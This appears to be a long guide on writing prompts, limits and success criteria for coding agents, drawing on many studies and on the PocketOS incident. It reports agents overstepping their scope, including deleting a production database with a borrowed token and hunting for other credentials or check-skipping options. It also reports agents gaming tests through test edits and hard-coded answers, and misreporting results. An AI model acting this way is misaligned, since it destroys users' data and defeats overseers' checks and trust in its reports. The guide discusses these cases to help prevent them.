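The results depended on the kind of system as well as the wording. Ji and colleagues sorted their operations into nine groups. In seven of them, the task is to change one bounded object, such as a branch, a package or a build file, and agents exceeded the necessary scope in 14.4% to 37.6% of all runs. The rate was 59.8% for deployment and traffic control, and 77.2% for infrastructure, capacity and monitoring. Safe success was between 24% and 35% in the first seven groups, but only 16.6% and 12.6%, respectively, in these two.

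The researchers' explanation is that one setting in such a system affects many things. Suppose a user asks an agent to silence a known alert. If the agent finds the right alert but writes a rule that silences everything with the label `team=payments`, it also silences the alert that would have reported an outage that night.

The two high figures are rough because the benchmark simulates heavy services like those in these groups, and the minimum scope is sometimes debatable. The paper is also inconsistent about the size of the last group, listing seven operations in one place and mentioning three in another. The direction of the difference is still plausible, so a prompt for a shared system should state the size of the change as well as the object: "Raise the processor quota of `reports-dev` from 8 to 12 cores. Change no other setting and no other project's quota."

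### The PocketOS deletion

The PocketOS incident shows how a task can spread from one system to another. The company's founder tells the story in Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. On 24 April 2026 the agent built into Cursor, a code editor, was running Claude Opus 4.6 on a routine task in the staging environment. Then, in his account:

1. The agent ran into a credential that did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the company's cloud provider, Railway.
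2. It looked for an API token, a key that lets a program give orders to an online service, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains.
3. It sent Railway a single delete request. Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation, and the volume turned out to hold the production database and its backups.

PocketOS restored its data from a three-month-old copy. The next morning, car-rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

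Part of the problem was the instructions. Crane's post does not quote the task prompt, so outsiders can only infer what it lacked. Ji and colleagues treat this as a case of missing scope, in which the user meant staging but the instruction did not restrict the agent to it. A fuller prompt could have named the one staging service the agent was allowed to change, prohibited deleting data, and told the agent to stop if a credential failed.

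PocketOS had written safety rules. The one the agent quoted afterwards forbids destructive *git* commands unless the user asks for them, so it didn't cover a deletion made through Railway's API. A rule against deleting data by any means would have covered it, though the agent might not have obeyed. The agent also wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions against reading the agent's explanation as a confession, since a model generates such explanations from the conversation.

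The other part is a permissions problem, which could have been prevented without better wording. A token made for managing domains could also delete storage. Crane complains that every Railway token had full authority. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that narrower tokens existed, including ones tied to a single project or environment, but concedes that the token creation steps did not make the choice obvious. On either account, the token could do much more than its job required. A token limited to staging could not have reached the production volume, whatever the agent believed about it.

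Railway's website already held deleted volumes for 48 hours so that users could change their minds, but its API deleted them immediately. A week after the incident, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same delay for the API. The company also delayed the deletion of backups.

### "Clean up the old staging branch", written out

Requests to tidy up are especially risky because they ask an agent to delete things without specifying which. In one scenario in *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the user asks for a cleanup of a folder with five files. Two are rubbish, and one, `.env.old`, is the only copy of the production passwords. Three of the four agents shown deleted `.env.old`. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the company's incident log in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed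 the branches on the shared server, matched them against a pattern and issued a delete command. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

"Clean up the old staging branch" has the same gaps. The branch could be a local copy or the shared one. It could be last year's `staging-2025-q4`, or the long-standing branch `staging`, which the staging environment still runs from. "Clean up" could mean deleting the branch or only removing stray files from it. A full instruction for the shared branch might read:

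> Delete the branch `staging-2025-q4` from the remote `origin`, which is our `shop` repository on GitHub. Its last commit should be `9f3c2ab`.
>
> Delete nothing else, and leave all other remote branches and tags as they are, especially `staging`, which our staging environment runs from. Do not touch any server, database or deployment setting.
>
> 1. Run `git fetch origin`, then save the output of `git ls-remote --heads origin`.
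> 2. Keep a local copy: `git branch keep-staging-2025-q4 9f3c2ab`.
> 3. Check that no open pull request uses the branch.
> 4. Run `git push --dry-run origin --delete staging-2025-q4`. The output should name only that branch.
> 5. Run `git push --force-with-lease=staging-2025-q4:9f3c2ab origin --delete staging-2025-q4`.
> 6. List the remote branches again and compare. Only `staging-2025-q4` should be gone.
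>
> If any of steps 1 to 4 gives an unexpected result, stop and report it without deleting anything. If GitHub refuses a command, stop as well. Do not look for another credential or another way to delete the branch.
>
> If step 6 shows any other difference, report it and do not try to repair it. End your report with the command that restores the branch: `git push origin keep-staging-2025-q4:refs/heads/staging-2025-q4`.

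The commit number identifies the exact state of the branch the user has in mind. If a colleague has added work since that commit, the long option in step 5 makes Git refuse the deletion, whether or not the agent notices the change.

A dry run prints what a command would do without doing it. Here it shows which branch Git would delete, but not who still relies on that branch, so step 3 looks for open pull requests. For tools that have no dry run, the prompt can ask the agent to list every object the command would match and to continue only if the list contains exactly the expected one.

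The ban on other credentials and methods addresses something agents are known to do. Besides the PocketOS case, Anthropic's log includes an agent that got an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. Another agent, when a check blocked its deployment, tried again with an option that skips the check. Both actions look like persistence in pursuing the task, so a stop condition should describe the obstacle ("if GitHub refuses a command") and rule out working around it.

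Rollback needs preparation before the change. The copy in step 2 sits in the agent's working folder, so if the agent runs in a container that disappears afterwards, the copy must be stored somewhere more durable. The prompt should also specify who decides to roll back. Abdelwahab observes that an agent tends to keep going after a mistake and sometimes makes matters worse. The user has time to decide what to do about a deleted branch, but a failed release may need a faster response. For a release, the user can authorize one specific step in the prompt, such as "If the health check still fails after five minutes, return to version 4.1.2 once, then stop and report."

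The experiments support giving the exact name and stating the limits. The support for the dry run, stop condition and rollback comes from incident reports and ordinary operations practice. These take time to write, and a low-risk job does not need all of them. For example, the prompt "Delete my local branch `staging-2025-q4` with `git branch -d` and leave the remote alone" is enough for removing a merged branch from one's own machine, because `git branch -d` will not delete a branch with unmerged work.

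### Why written limits do not replace access controls

Qu and colleagues tested how much a written limit reduces out-of-scope actions. They ran 76 scenarios in Claude Code with three models, each with and without a paragraph stating what the user had consented to. Removing the paragraph raised the share of runs with an out-of-scope action from 0.0% to 17.1% for GLM-4.6, from 3.9% to 21.1% for MiniMax M2.7 and from 3.9% to 15.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The effect was much smaller, at 2.6 points for GLM-4.6, in a broader set of 500 scenarios that also varied the files, distractions and style of the prompt. The first figures therefore describe situations in which agents are particularly likely to overstep.

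Written limits clearly help, as the constraint results of Huang and colleagues also showed, but they don't prevent every violation. Sonnet 4.6 still overstepped in three of 76 runs (3.9%) with the limits spelled out. That rate may be acceptable in a disposable copy of a project, but not where a single violation could delete a customer database.

The choice of harness made a bigger difference than the paragraph did. On the 500 scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, with its permission checks switched off, and in 1.1% in OpenHands, a harness that stops to ask before continuing. The extra caution did not seem to reduce task completion. Across the three models run in both harnesses, agents completed 74.8% of tasks in OpenHands and 69.9% in Claude Code. The absolute overstep rates are probably somewhat high, since a human check of 50 verdicts found that about a quarter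 of the runs marked as oversteps were harmless, all in one type of scenario.

The harness runs the model's commands, so it can enforce limits that a written instruction can't. Anthropic states in its Claude Code documentation that instructions in a prompt or in CLAUDE.md shape what the model tries to do but do not change what the harness allows.

Permission rules that match the text of a command also have gaps. A rule that blocks commands beginning with `git push` would stop step 5 of the example, but it would miss `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. Anthropic therefore warns that such rules do not form a security boundary around a program, and recommends a sandbox, which restricts file and network access however the agent phrases the command. Limits enforced at the destination are firmer still. If `staging` and `main` are marked as protected, GitHub refuses to delete them, and a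 credential that covers only the `shop` repository gives no access to a database.

Asking a person to approve each command is weaker protection than it sounds. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions where researchers had replaced one approval request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, and about 5% of the time once they had seen 50 or more requests. They had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects, but real users approve 97% of approval requests.

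An automatic classifier, which reviews each risky command before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands. The programmer Simon Willison notes that this still leaves 11%. In an earlier test on 52 real cases of overreach, the classifier missed 17%. In those cases it usually detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" as consent to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a branch. The classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's commands, so a prompt that names the permitted action also helps it decide correctly.

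Access controls cannot replace the prompt's wording. A credential that allows an agent to delete `staging-2025-q4` will usually also allow it to delete `staging-2026-q1`, so the agent can learn only from the prompt which one the user wants deleted. For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions, even with the classifier on.

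## Writing success criteria and tests

An agent needs to know when it has finished, as well as the target and limits that define where it may act. A success criterion makes the end point clear if a command or measurement can return pass or fail without relying on the agent's judgement.

### From a wish to a criterion

Suppose a user is worried about programs that guess passwords and writes, "Stop people hammering the login page." An agent could do that by blocking busy addresses for a day, delaying every login by two seconds or adding a picture puzzle. Numbers narrow the choice: the login route should handle at most 5 attempts per client address in any 60 seconds, and refuse further attempts with status 429, the standard web response for "too many requests". The next step is to list inputs and the output that each should produce:

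| Time | Request | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 s | Five attempts from address A | As now: 200 for a right password, 401 for a wrong one |
| 5 s | Sixth attempt from A, with the right password | 429, with the header `Retry-After: 55` |
| 5 s | First attempt from address B | As now |
| 60 s | Another attempt from A | As now |
| 60.5 s | Another attempt from A | 429 |

Writing the second row means deciding whether a correct password gets through once the limit is reached, which the wish left open. The last two rows are edge cases. At 60 seconds the first attempt no longer counts, so the address may try again, but only if the refused attempt at 5 seconds didn't count either. At 60.5 seconds the address has again made five attempts within a minute. A simple limiter that resets its counter every 60 seconds would allow this attempt, so the row distinguishes "in any 60 seconds"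 from "once a minute".

The full prompt adds a command and a list of what must stay the same:

> Limit attempts on `POST /login` to 5 per client address in any 60 seconds. Answer further attempts with status 429 and a `Retry-After` header that gives the seconds to wait. Refused attempts don't count towards the limit. Turn the cases in the table into tests in `tests/login-limit.test.ts`. Send the requests to the real `/login` route, and use a fake clock so the tests don't have to wait a minute. Don't change any other route, the text of the existing login errors or any existing test. The task is done when `npm test` passes with the new tests included. Show me the output.

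The table specifies the status code and the waiting time because other programs rely on them. It leaves open the wording of the new error message and the names of internal functions. Tests that check such details can reject correct work, as the benchmark test that required the name `get_annotation` did. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) calls these tests overspecified. If a name matters, the prompt should give it. In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), agents built 104 code libraries from written descriptions, and a common cause of failure was a function signature or class attribute that differed from what the tests required.

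### Operations and visual work

"Deploy the new version and make sure it's healthy" needs a measurement over a stated period:

> Deploy version 4.2.0 of `checkout`. The deployment has succeeded if, for ten minutes after the last copy starts, all four copies answer `/health` with status 200 and at most 0.5% of customer requests fail with a server error. If `checkout` receives fewer than 2,000 requests in that time, report the result as unknown.

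The health check shows that the program is running, and the error rate shows whether customers can use it. The minimum number of requests matters because a service with no traffic at night has an error rate of zero. Zafar (2026), in *Don't ask your coding agent if it worked*, argues that a check has three possible results: the work succeeded, it failed, or the check didn't run in full. In most of the setups he has seen, an incomplete check counts as a success, for example when a test times out and reports no failure.

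For visual work, Anthropic suggests comparing a browser screenshot with the design. "Make the pricing page match the mock" could become:

> With the sample data loaded, take screenshots of `/pricing` at 1440 × 900 and 390 × 844 pixels and compare them with the two images in `mocks/`. At most 1% of pixels may differ, ignoring the customer photo. No text may be cut off, and a keyboard user must be able to reach and press "Buy".

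Besides helping some customers, the keyboard requirement rules out a page that is only a picture of the mock, which would pass the pixel comparison.

### Giving the agent tests in advance

An agent that can run the tests usually passes more of them. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) had agents rebuild an interactive data table, written for the web framework React, as a reusable library for another framework, Angular. They did 18 runs using GitHub's Copilot CLI with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and scored each run on the same 222 tests of behaviour. In six runs the agents had no access to the tests and passed between 148 and 189. In the other twelve they could run the suite and see which tests failed, but couldn't see the tests' code. Eleven of those runs scored 221 or 222, and the twelfth, in which the agent never ran the suite, scored 161.

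*NL2Repo-Bench* reports a similar result. Its best agent passed 40.2% of the tests when it worked from the description alone. Revealing all the tests in advance raised scores substantially, but they stayed below 60%, so the libraries were still hard to build even with the tests.

Providing tests may improve results less when the repairs are small. Latitude, a company whose product records what agents do, ran five models from mid-2026 on 18 tasks with and without the test suite, for a total of 410 runs. All five fixed the bugs and differed mainly in cost and speed. Because every model could solve these tasks, the experiment cannot show whether tests help on harder ones.

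### Asking the agent to write tests

Telling an agent to write its own tests has had much less effect. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran four models on all 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. They told two to write at least one new test file and the other two to write none, then compared the results with public runs that used the ordinary prompt.

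| Model | Added instruction | Solved, ordinary prompt | Solved, new prompt | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a new test file | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a new test file | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no new test files | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no new test files | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the differences in solved problems is statistically significant, although the instruction did change the agents' behavior. GPT-5.2 hardly ever wrote test files by default, but with the instruction it began writing them on 93.2% of the problems. Its results changed from failed to solved on 27 problems and from solved to failed on another 27, which can happen by chance alone.

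Agents in every condition could still run the project's existing tests, so the experiment doesn't show that testing is useless. It also doesn't rule out a modest loss from forbidding new tests. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the plausible range runs from a loss of 6.4 points to a gain of 1.2. One reason for the weak effect may be that the test files contained more statements that print a value for the agent to look at than statements that check a value against an expected one.

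*TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) reports that telling a model to write tests before code made it break more existing tests. Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small model, attempted 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified. With the ordinary prompt, its changes broke 6.08% of the tests that had previously passed. The figure rose to 9.94% when the prompt told it to write tests first, and fell to 1.82% when it also received a file listing which existing tests belonged to which source files. The model solved 31, 31 and 29 problems in these three conditions, respectively.

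Those percentages depend heavily on very few problems. Under each of the three prompts, 25 or 26 changes broke at least one test. Four problems account for 683 of the 799 broken tests under the test-first prompt, and the agent with the file submitted no change for those four. The study is therefore weak evidence that test-first instructions are harmful. Naming the tests the agent should run still takes little effort, and it saves the agent from searching for them.

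Other results are mixed. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), reminding GPT-5 about tests before it edited any code barely changed its resolve rate, which went from 44.4% to 44.0%. *TDD-Agent* (2026) found that test-first prompts worked better than other prompting styles for three models on LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained programming problems. Its prompt asks for three to five concrete cases and has the model work out each expected output step by step, using small inputs to avoid arithmetic mistakes. The model can derive the right answers because the problems' rules are complete, but a bug report often doesn't include enough information to do this.

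This is also why a person should read the tests an agent writes. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) tested how well four agents, including Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, could turn written specifications into automatic checks. None produced faithful checks for more than 63% of the 291 tasks. False alarms came from checks that were stricter than the specification.

*On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) warns that tests written after the code may depend on the code they are supposed to examine. If the limiter wrongly admits the attempt at 60.5 seconds, an agent that derives its tests from the finished code may record that as the expected result. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that coding agents tend to add mocks, which are stand-ins for real components such as a database. A test with too many mocks can pass even if the real parts don't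 work together.

The limiter prompt avoids most of these problems because the user supplies the expected results. The agent only has to translate them into code, and the user can check the five tests against the five rows in a minute or two.

### Why passing tests is not the same as being done

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured how often project maintainers would accept AI-written changes that pass the tests. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. They were not told whether a person or a model had written each change.

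Maintainers disagree with one another, so METR also showed them human-written changes that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these. After adjusting for this, METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected AI changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke different code or failed to solve the reported problem.

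The agents had one attempt, without the feedback a human contributor would normally get, and METR expects that better prompting could remove many of the objections. The models are also old by now, but newer ones still have the problem. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) describes a benchmark from the AI company Cognition that scores changes by whether a maintainer would merge them. The leading model in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the hardest tasks. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examined changes that had passed their tests and found code the task didn't need. On one benchmark, DeepSWE, about a quarter of the pieces of code agents wrote as part of a fix were unneeded.

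A prompt can state some of what maintainers look for. Anthropic's *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* (2026) recommends writing down the corrections a reviewer keeps making by hand. One example rule rejects any database change that deletes a column without first moving the data. Another requires error logs to include the request's ID and never its contents. Both rules give a clear pass or fail, although no general-purpose tool would check for them.

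Tests can also miss part of the behaviour. All five tests of the limiter could pass even if the site runs as two processes that each keep their own count. An attacker could then exceed the limit, making up to ten attempts a minute, and tests that start only one process wouldn't reveal it. A sixth test with two processes would, but the user has to know that the site runs that way.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such gaps matter in larger programs. Its 30 tasks range from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. Agents could run tests of each feature separately, and the researchers then ran hidden tests that used several features together, as the specification required. In a database task, for instance, the visible tests covered joining, grouping and filtering one at a time, and a hidden test combined them in one query.

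Nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size, while stronger models had smaller gaps. Zhao and colleagues call the gap "reward hacking", but ordinary mistakes in connecting the parts would also produce it. In either case, the criteria for a larger feature should include at least one test that uses the parts together.

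### When agents satisfy the test and miss the intent

Some agents exploit the tests. One agent in *SpecBench* was asked to build a compiler but instead wrote 2,900 lines of code that looked up the known test inputs in a table. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often this happens and what reduces it. They altered tests to contradict the written task, for example by changing an expected result from 2 to 3. No solution that followed the task could pass, so any pass meant the agent had edited the tests, written a special case for them or found some other trick.

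One study compared four prompts on short programming problems, and all four prohibited changing the tests. With the two loosest prompts, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 cheated in more than 85% of cases. The strictest prompt told the agent to judge the tests critically and, if any were wrong, to "STOP, identify them and explain why they are incorrect". With that prompt, o3 cheated in 33% of cases, and GPT-5's rate fell from as high as 92% to 1%.

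Part of the original 92% may be due to an unclear instruction. The agent couldn't both follow the specification and pass all the tests, but the loosest prompt called for both and didn't state which took priority. A writer can remove that ambiguity by adding, "If a test contradicts this description, the description is right."

Wording did less on realistic repairs that involved several files. GPT-5 cheated in 66% of those with a loose prompt and still in 54% with a strict one, while Claude Opus 4.1 went from 55% to 50%. Other measures worked better:

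- **A way to stop.** The researchers told agents to submit a fixed phrase requesting human help if they found an error in the task. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.
- **Read-only tests.** These helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by editing tests. They didn't prevent special cases.
- **Hidden tests.** Cheating fell almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the ordinary, possible tasks.

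These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may cheat less on contradictory tests. In 2026, Ma and colleagues found a different problem in a task where all the tests were correct. They asked the agent for a reusable library and ruled out "monolithic demos", but the tests ran against a demonstration page because a library has no behaviour to observe until something uses it. In seven of the twelve runs with access to the tests, the agent put at least one tested function directly into the demonstration page, and the library either lacked that function or contained an unused copy. In one run the agent produced a single file of 1,758 lines and no library, yet it reported the work as implemented with "222 passed", where the researchers counted 221.

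Describing the tests in the prompt as "a development aid, not as the goal" may have helped Claude Opus 4.7. It delivered a working library in all three runs with that wording, but in only one of three when the prompt left out that sentence and some other guidance. GPT-5.5 did not deliver a working library in any run in which it used the tests, whatever the wording. This evidence is weak because each condition had only three runs and the prompts differed in several ways at once.

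A firmer remedy is to test the thing the user asked for. For a library, the check could install the finished package in an empty project and use it there. For the limiter, the tests send requests to the real `/login` route, since a test of an internal function could pass even if the route never called it. Ma and colleagues also checked what tests covered by disabling the library's code and running them again. All 29 tests of column resizing still passed when the demonstration page held its own copy of the code, but 12 of the 29 failed when the page used the library.

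A user can also hold back a few test cases and run them after the agent stops. These cases should follow from the stated rule, as they did in *SpecBench*, so that a correct solution passes even though the agent never saw them. New inputs serve the same purpose. Zafar describes a study of Claude Code in which a program for graphics processors passed only if it gave the right results on newly generated random numbers and ran faster than the original, regardless of what the agent reported.

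### When no change is needed

The criteria so far assume that there is work to do, but a bug report may be out of date because a colleague has already fixed the problem. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 200 problems from SWE-bench Verified after applying the correct fix to each. The right response was to leave the code alone, so an agent failed if it changed anything other than tests, comments or documentation.

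The five models changed working code in 35% to 65% of cases when given only the bug report, even though the latest commit had already fixed the bug. The researchers then tried different instructions with two of the models. The table shows how often each model correctly left the code alone.

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
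| Reproduce the problem, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the problem; if it is gone, say so and change nothing; otherwise fix it | 80.5% | 88.5% |

When asked to reproduce the problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised in 79.5% of runs that the bug was already fixed, but it often edited the code anyway. It recognised this almost as often as with the last prompt (81.0%), but the last prompt also reduced unnecessary edits by giving it permission to finish without a change. The last prompt didn't measurably reduce the number of real bugs that either model fixed. More reasoning did not have the same effect as this permission, since GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at the lowest effort setting and 65.8% at the highest.

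A larger effect, from 24% to 77% for GPT-5.4 mini, has circulated in blog posts such as Seven's *Coding Agents Aren't Broken. The Instructions Are*. It comes from an earlier report by the same ETH Zurich group, which used 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified and 135 from newer, less familiar projects. The two sets of tasks explain at least part of the difference in size, and the effect has the same direction in both.

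Permission to do nothing can make agents overlook remaining work when a bug is only partly fixed. Gloaguen and colleagues applied a weaker model's faulty repairs to 150 problems, so the code still needed fixing. Given only the bug report, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly left the code unchanged in 70.7% of cases, and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. Adding the instruction that had helped before raised these figures to 81.3% and 93.6%. The agents presumably tried the example in the report, saw it work and stopped.

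A table of cases gives the agent more to try than one example. The prompt for the limiter could therefore end like this:

> Before you edit any code, write the tests and run them. If they all pass, the limit already works, so keep the new tests, change nothing else and tell me. This is a successful result. If any test fails, the limit is missing or incomplete, so fix it, even if most of the tests pass. If a case contradicts the description or an existing test, stop and tell me which one. If you can't run the tests, say so and don't report the task as done.

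The first instruction closely follows the one Gloaguen and colleagues tested, and the third resembles the wording that reduced cheating in *ImpossibleBench*. The second is meant to counter the problem with partial repairs, but none of these studies tested whether it does.

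## Letting the agent check its work and try again

Tests are useful before the work is finished as well as after. If the agent can run them during the task, each failure gives it something specific to repair. Developers call this cycle a feedback loop:

1. The agent makes a change.
2. It runs the check.
3. It reads the result.
4. If the check failed, it revises the change and runs the check again.
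5. It stops when the check passes or when it reaches a limit.

Agents can check their work without being told to, but they often don't. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that agents followed only 6.2% to 13.6% of their file-editing turns with a recognisable check before they edited again or finished.

### What the prompt has to supply

For the loop to run unattended, the agent needs a command, a working environment, permission to use both, a limit on attempts and instructions for reporting failure. Some of this can go in a standing instruction file. Written out in full, it might read:

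> Check your work with `make test`. It needs the test database, which `make test-db` starts. You may run both commands as often as you need without asking. A passing run ends with "214 passed, 0 failed". If the check fails, read the output, revise the code and run the check again. Stop after five revisions, or sooner if three in a row leave the same test failing with the same message. If you stop without a pass, don't report the task as done. Tell me which tests fail, paste the last output and say what you tried.

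Anthropic recommends wrapping the whole check in one such command, which should return a non-zero exit code when anything fails. An exit code is the number a program returns when it ends, and zero means success. Anthropic also recommends showing the agent what healthy output looks like, so it can recognise a run that stopped early.

An agent that lacks details about its environment can use up many attempts. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that failed eight times to start one group of tests because it kept using the wrong command. When it found the project's own test script, all 31 tests passed at once.

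The instruction about failure matters because some tasks can't be completed as written. In a small pilot, *Truthgate* (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter model tasks whose tests contradicted each other. When the prompt included the sentence "If the tests cannot all pass, say so", the model reported the failure in all 12 runs. Without that sentence, it submitted the work as "done" in 4 of 12 runs. Its written reports for those four runs did disclose the problem, but a script that reads only the status would have counted them as successes.

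### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose an agent gets a task right in half of its attempts, and a perfect check stops it at the first correct one. If the attempts are independent, the chance that three in a row are wrong is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%, so an agent allowed three attempts succeeds 87.5% of the time.

Now suppose the check also passes 30% of wrong attempts. Each attempt then has three possible outcomes:

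- right and accepted: 50%
- wrong but accepted: 0.5 × 0.3 = 15%
- wrong and rejected: 0.5 × 0.7 = 35%

The agent tries again only when the check rejects its result. The chance of a right result within three attempts is therefore 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.35² × 0.5 = 73.6%. Replacing 0.5 with 0.15 in the same sum gives a 22.1% chance that the check accepts a wrong result. The remaining 4.3% (0.35³) is the chance that all three attempts fail the check.

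| Attempts allowed | Right, perfect check | Right, weak check | Wrong but accepted, weak check | Unfinished, weak check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 15.0% | 35.0% |
| 2 | 75.0% | 67.5% | 20.3% | 12.3% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 73.6% | 22.1% | 4.3% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 76.9% | 23.1% | 0.0% |

With the weak check, further attempts soon stop helping. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula. Let *p* be the share of attempts that are right, *t* the share of right attempts that the check accepts and *f* the share of wrong attempts that it accepts. An attempt is both right and accepted with probability *a* = *tp*, and accepted at all with probability *s* = *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*). The chance of ending with a right result after up to *N* attempts is

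(*a* / *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*).

As *N* grows, this approaches *a* / *s*, the share of accepted attempts that are right. In the example, that limit is 0.5 / 0.65 = 76.9%, however many attempts the agent makes. Improving the check helps more than adding attempts. If the check passed only 10% of wrong attempts instead of 30%, three attempts would give a right result 82.6% of the time.

The weak check does more harm on hard tasks. If only 10% of attempts are right and the check still passes 30% of the wrong ones, 73% of the attempts it accepts are wrong. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found that, for this reason, extra attempts can make the overall result worse when wrong answers are harmful. The agent solves the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts go to the harder tasks, where an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong.

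### Why real attempts are not independent

The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. If an agent instead always solves half of its tasks and never solves the other half, its success rate is 50% whether it gets one attempt or three.

Real agents fall between these extremes. Bjarnason and colleagues report on an agent that resolved an average of 34.4% of problems per attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but would have solved 88% if attempts were independent and all problems equally hard. Iyengar reports a similar gap for a small model on mathematics problems, which solved 61% in ten attempts rather than the 96% expected under the same assumptions. The model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

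Repeated attempts at a task share its difficulty. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) also lists the prompt template and stored state as shared conditions, and proves that such conditions can never raise the chance of at least one success above what it would be if the attempts were independent. An omission in a shared prompt can affect every attempt. An agent that misreads the vague glossary request about "MySQL" and "mysql" once may misread it the same way three times.

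A rough correction is to count *k* attempts as *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, where *ρ* is the correlation between their successes. *UpSkill* (2026) calls this a heuristic. With a correlation of 0.5, three attempts count as about 1.5 independent ones.

In a feedback loop, the agent also sees its earlier failures. An error message that names a missing file, for example, can make the next attempt better than a fresh one. But the earlier code and reasoning stay in the agent's input and may keep it on a mistaken approach. The formula accounts for neither effect, so it is more useful for comparing checks than for predicting how well a particular loop will work.

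### What running code adds

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, tested the value of execution feedback by restricting it to different degrees. They gave three agents 200 bugs from two versions of SWE-bench under five conditions, for a total of 3,000 runs. In the strictest condition, the prompt prohibited running tests, and the project's dependencies were missing, so most attempts to run tests would fail anyway. In the loosest, the agent could run whatever it liked.

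| Agent and benchmark (100 bugs each) | Solved, tests prohibited | Solved, no restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Lite | 63% | 64% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Verified | 64% | 67% |
| Codex with GPT-5.2, Lite | 74% | 73% |
| Codex with GPT-5.2, Verified | 73% | 75% |

The average difference is 1.25 points, and none of the differences is statistically significant. Claude Code used 56% to 62% fewer tokens when tests were prohibited. An open-source agent with a much weaker model showed no average difference.

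With 100 bugs per comparison, the experiment could have missed a gain of a few points. When the researchers blocked test commands in the harness instead of the prompt, Claude Code solved 63% of the Verified bugs, four points below its unrestricted rate. SWE-bench also contains well-known bugs, and a capable model can fix many of them by reading the code, so the result may not apply to unfamiliar projects or to work where the agent has to measure something, such as speeding up a program.

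Running code may have helped so little because the agents chose their own checks, and those checks often passed bad repairs. Lin and colleagues looked at bugs that an agent failed to fix whether or not it could run code. Among the unrestricted runs in which the agent ran something after its first edit, at least one of its own checks passed in 65 of 80 Claude Code failures and all 52 Codex failures.

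*FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend software in stages, provides data for estimating how weak such checks are. Agents ended 73.8% of stages with their own tests passing, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests for the new feature, barely more than the 50.4% for all stages. These figures imply that the agents' tests accepted about 77% of correct work and about 70% of incorrect work. When *f* is that high, a loop mostly accepts the agent's first attempt, whether or not it is correct.

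Execution feedback helps an agent much more when the check measures what the user wants. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, agents that ran the tests used to score them passed nearly all of those tests, far more than agents without access. Part of that advantage came from code tailored to the tests, but the result shows that agents can act on informative failures.

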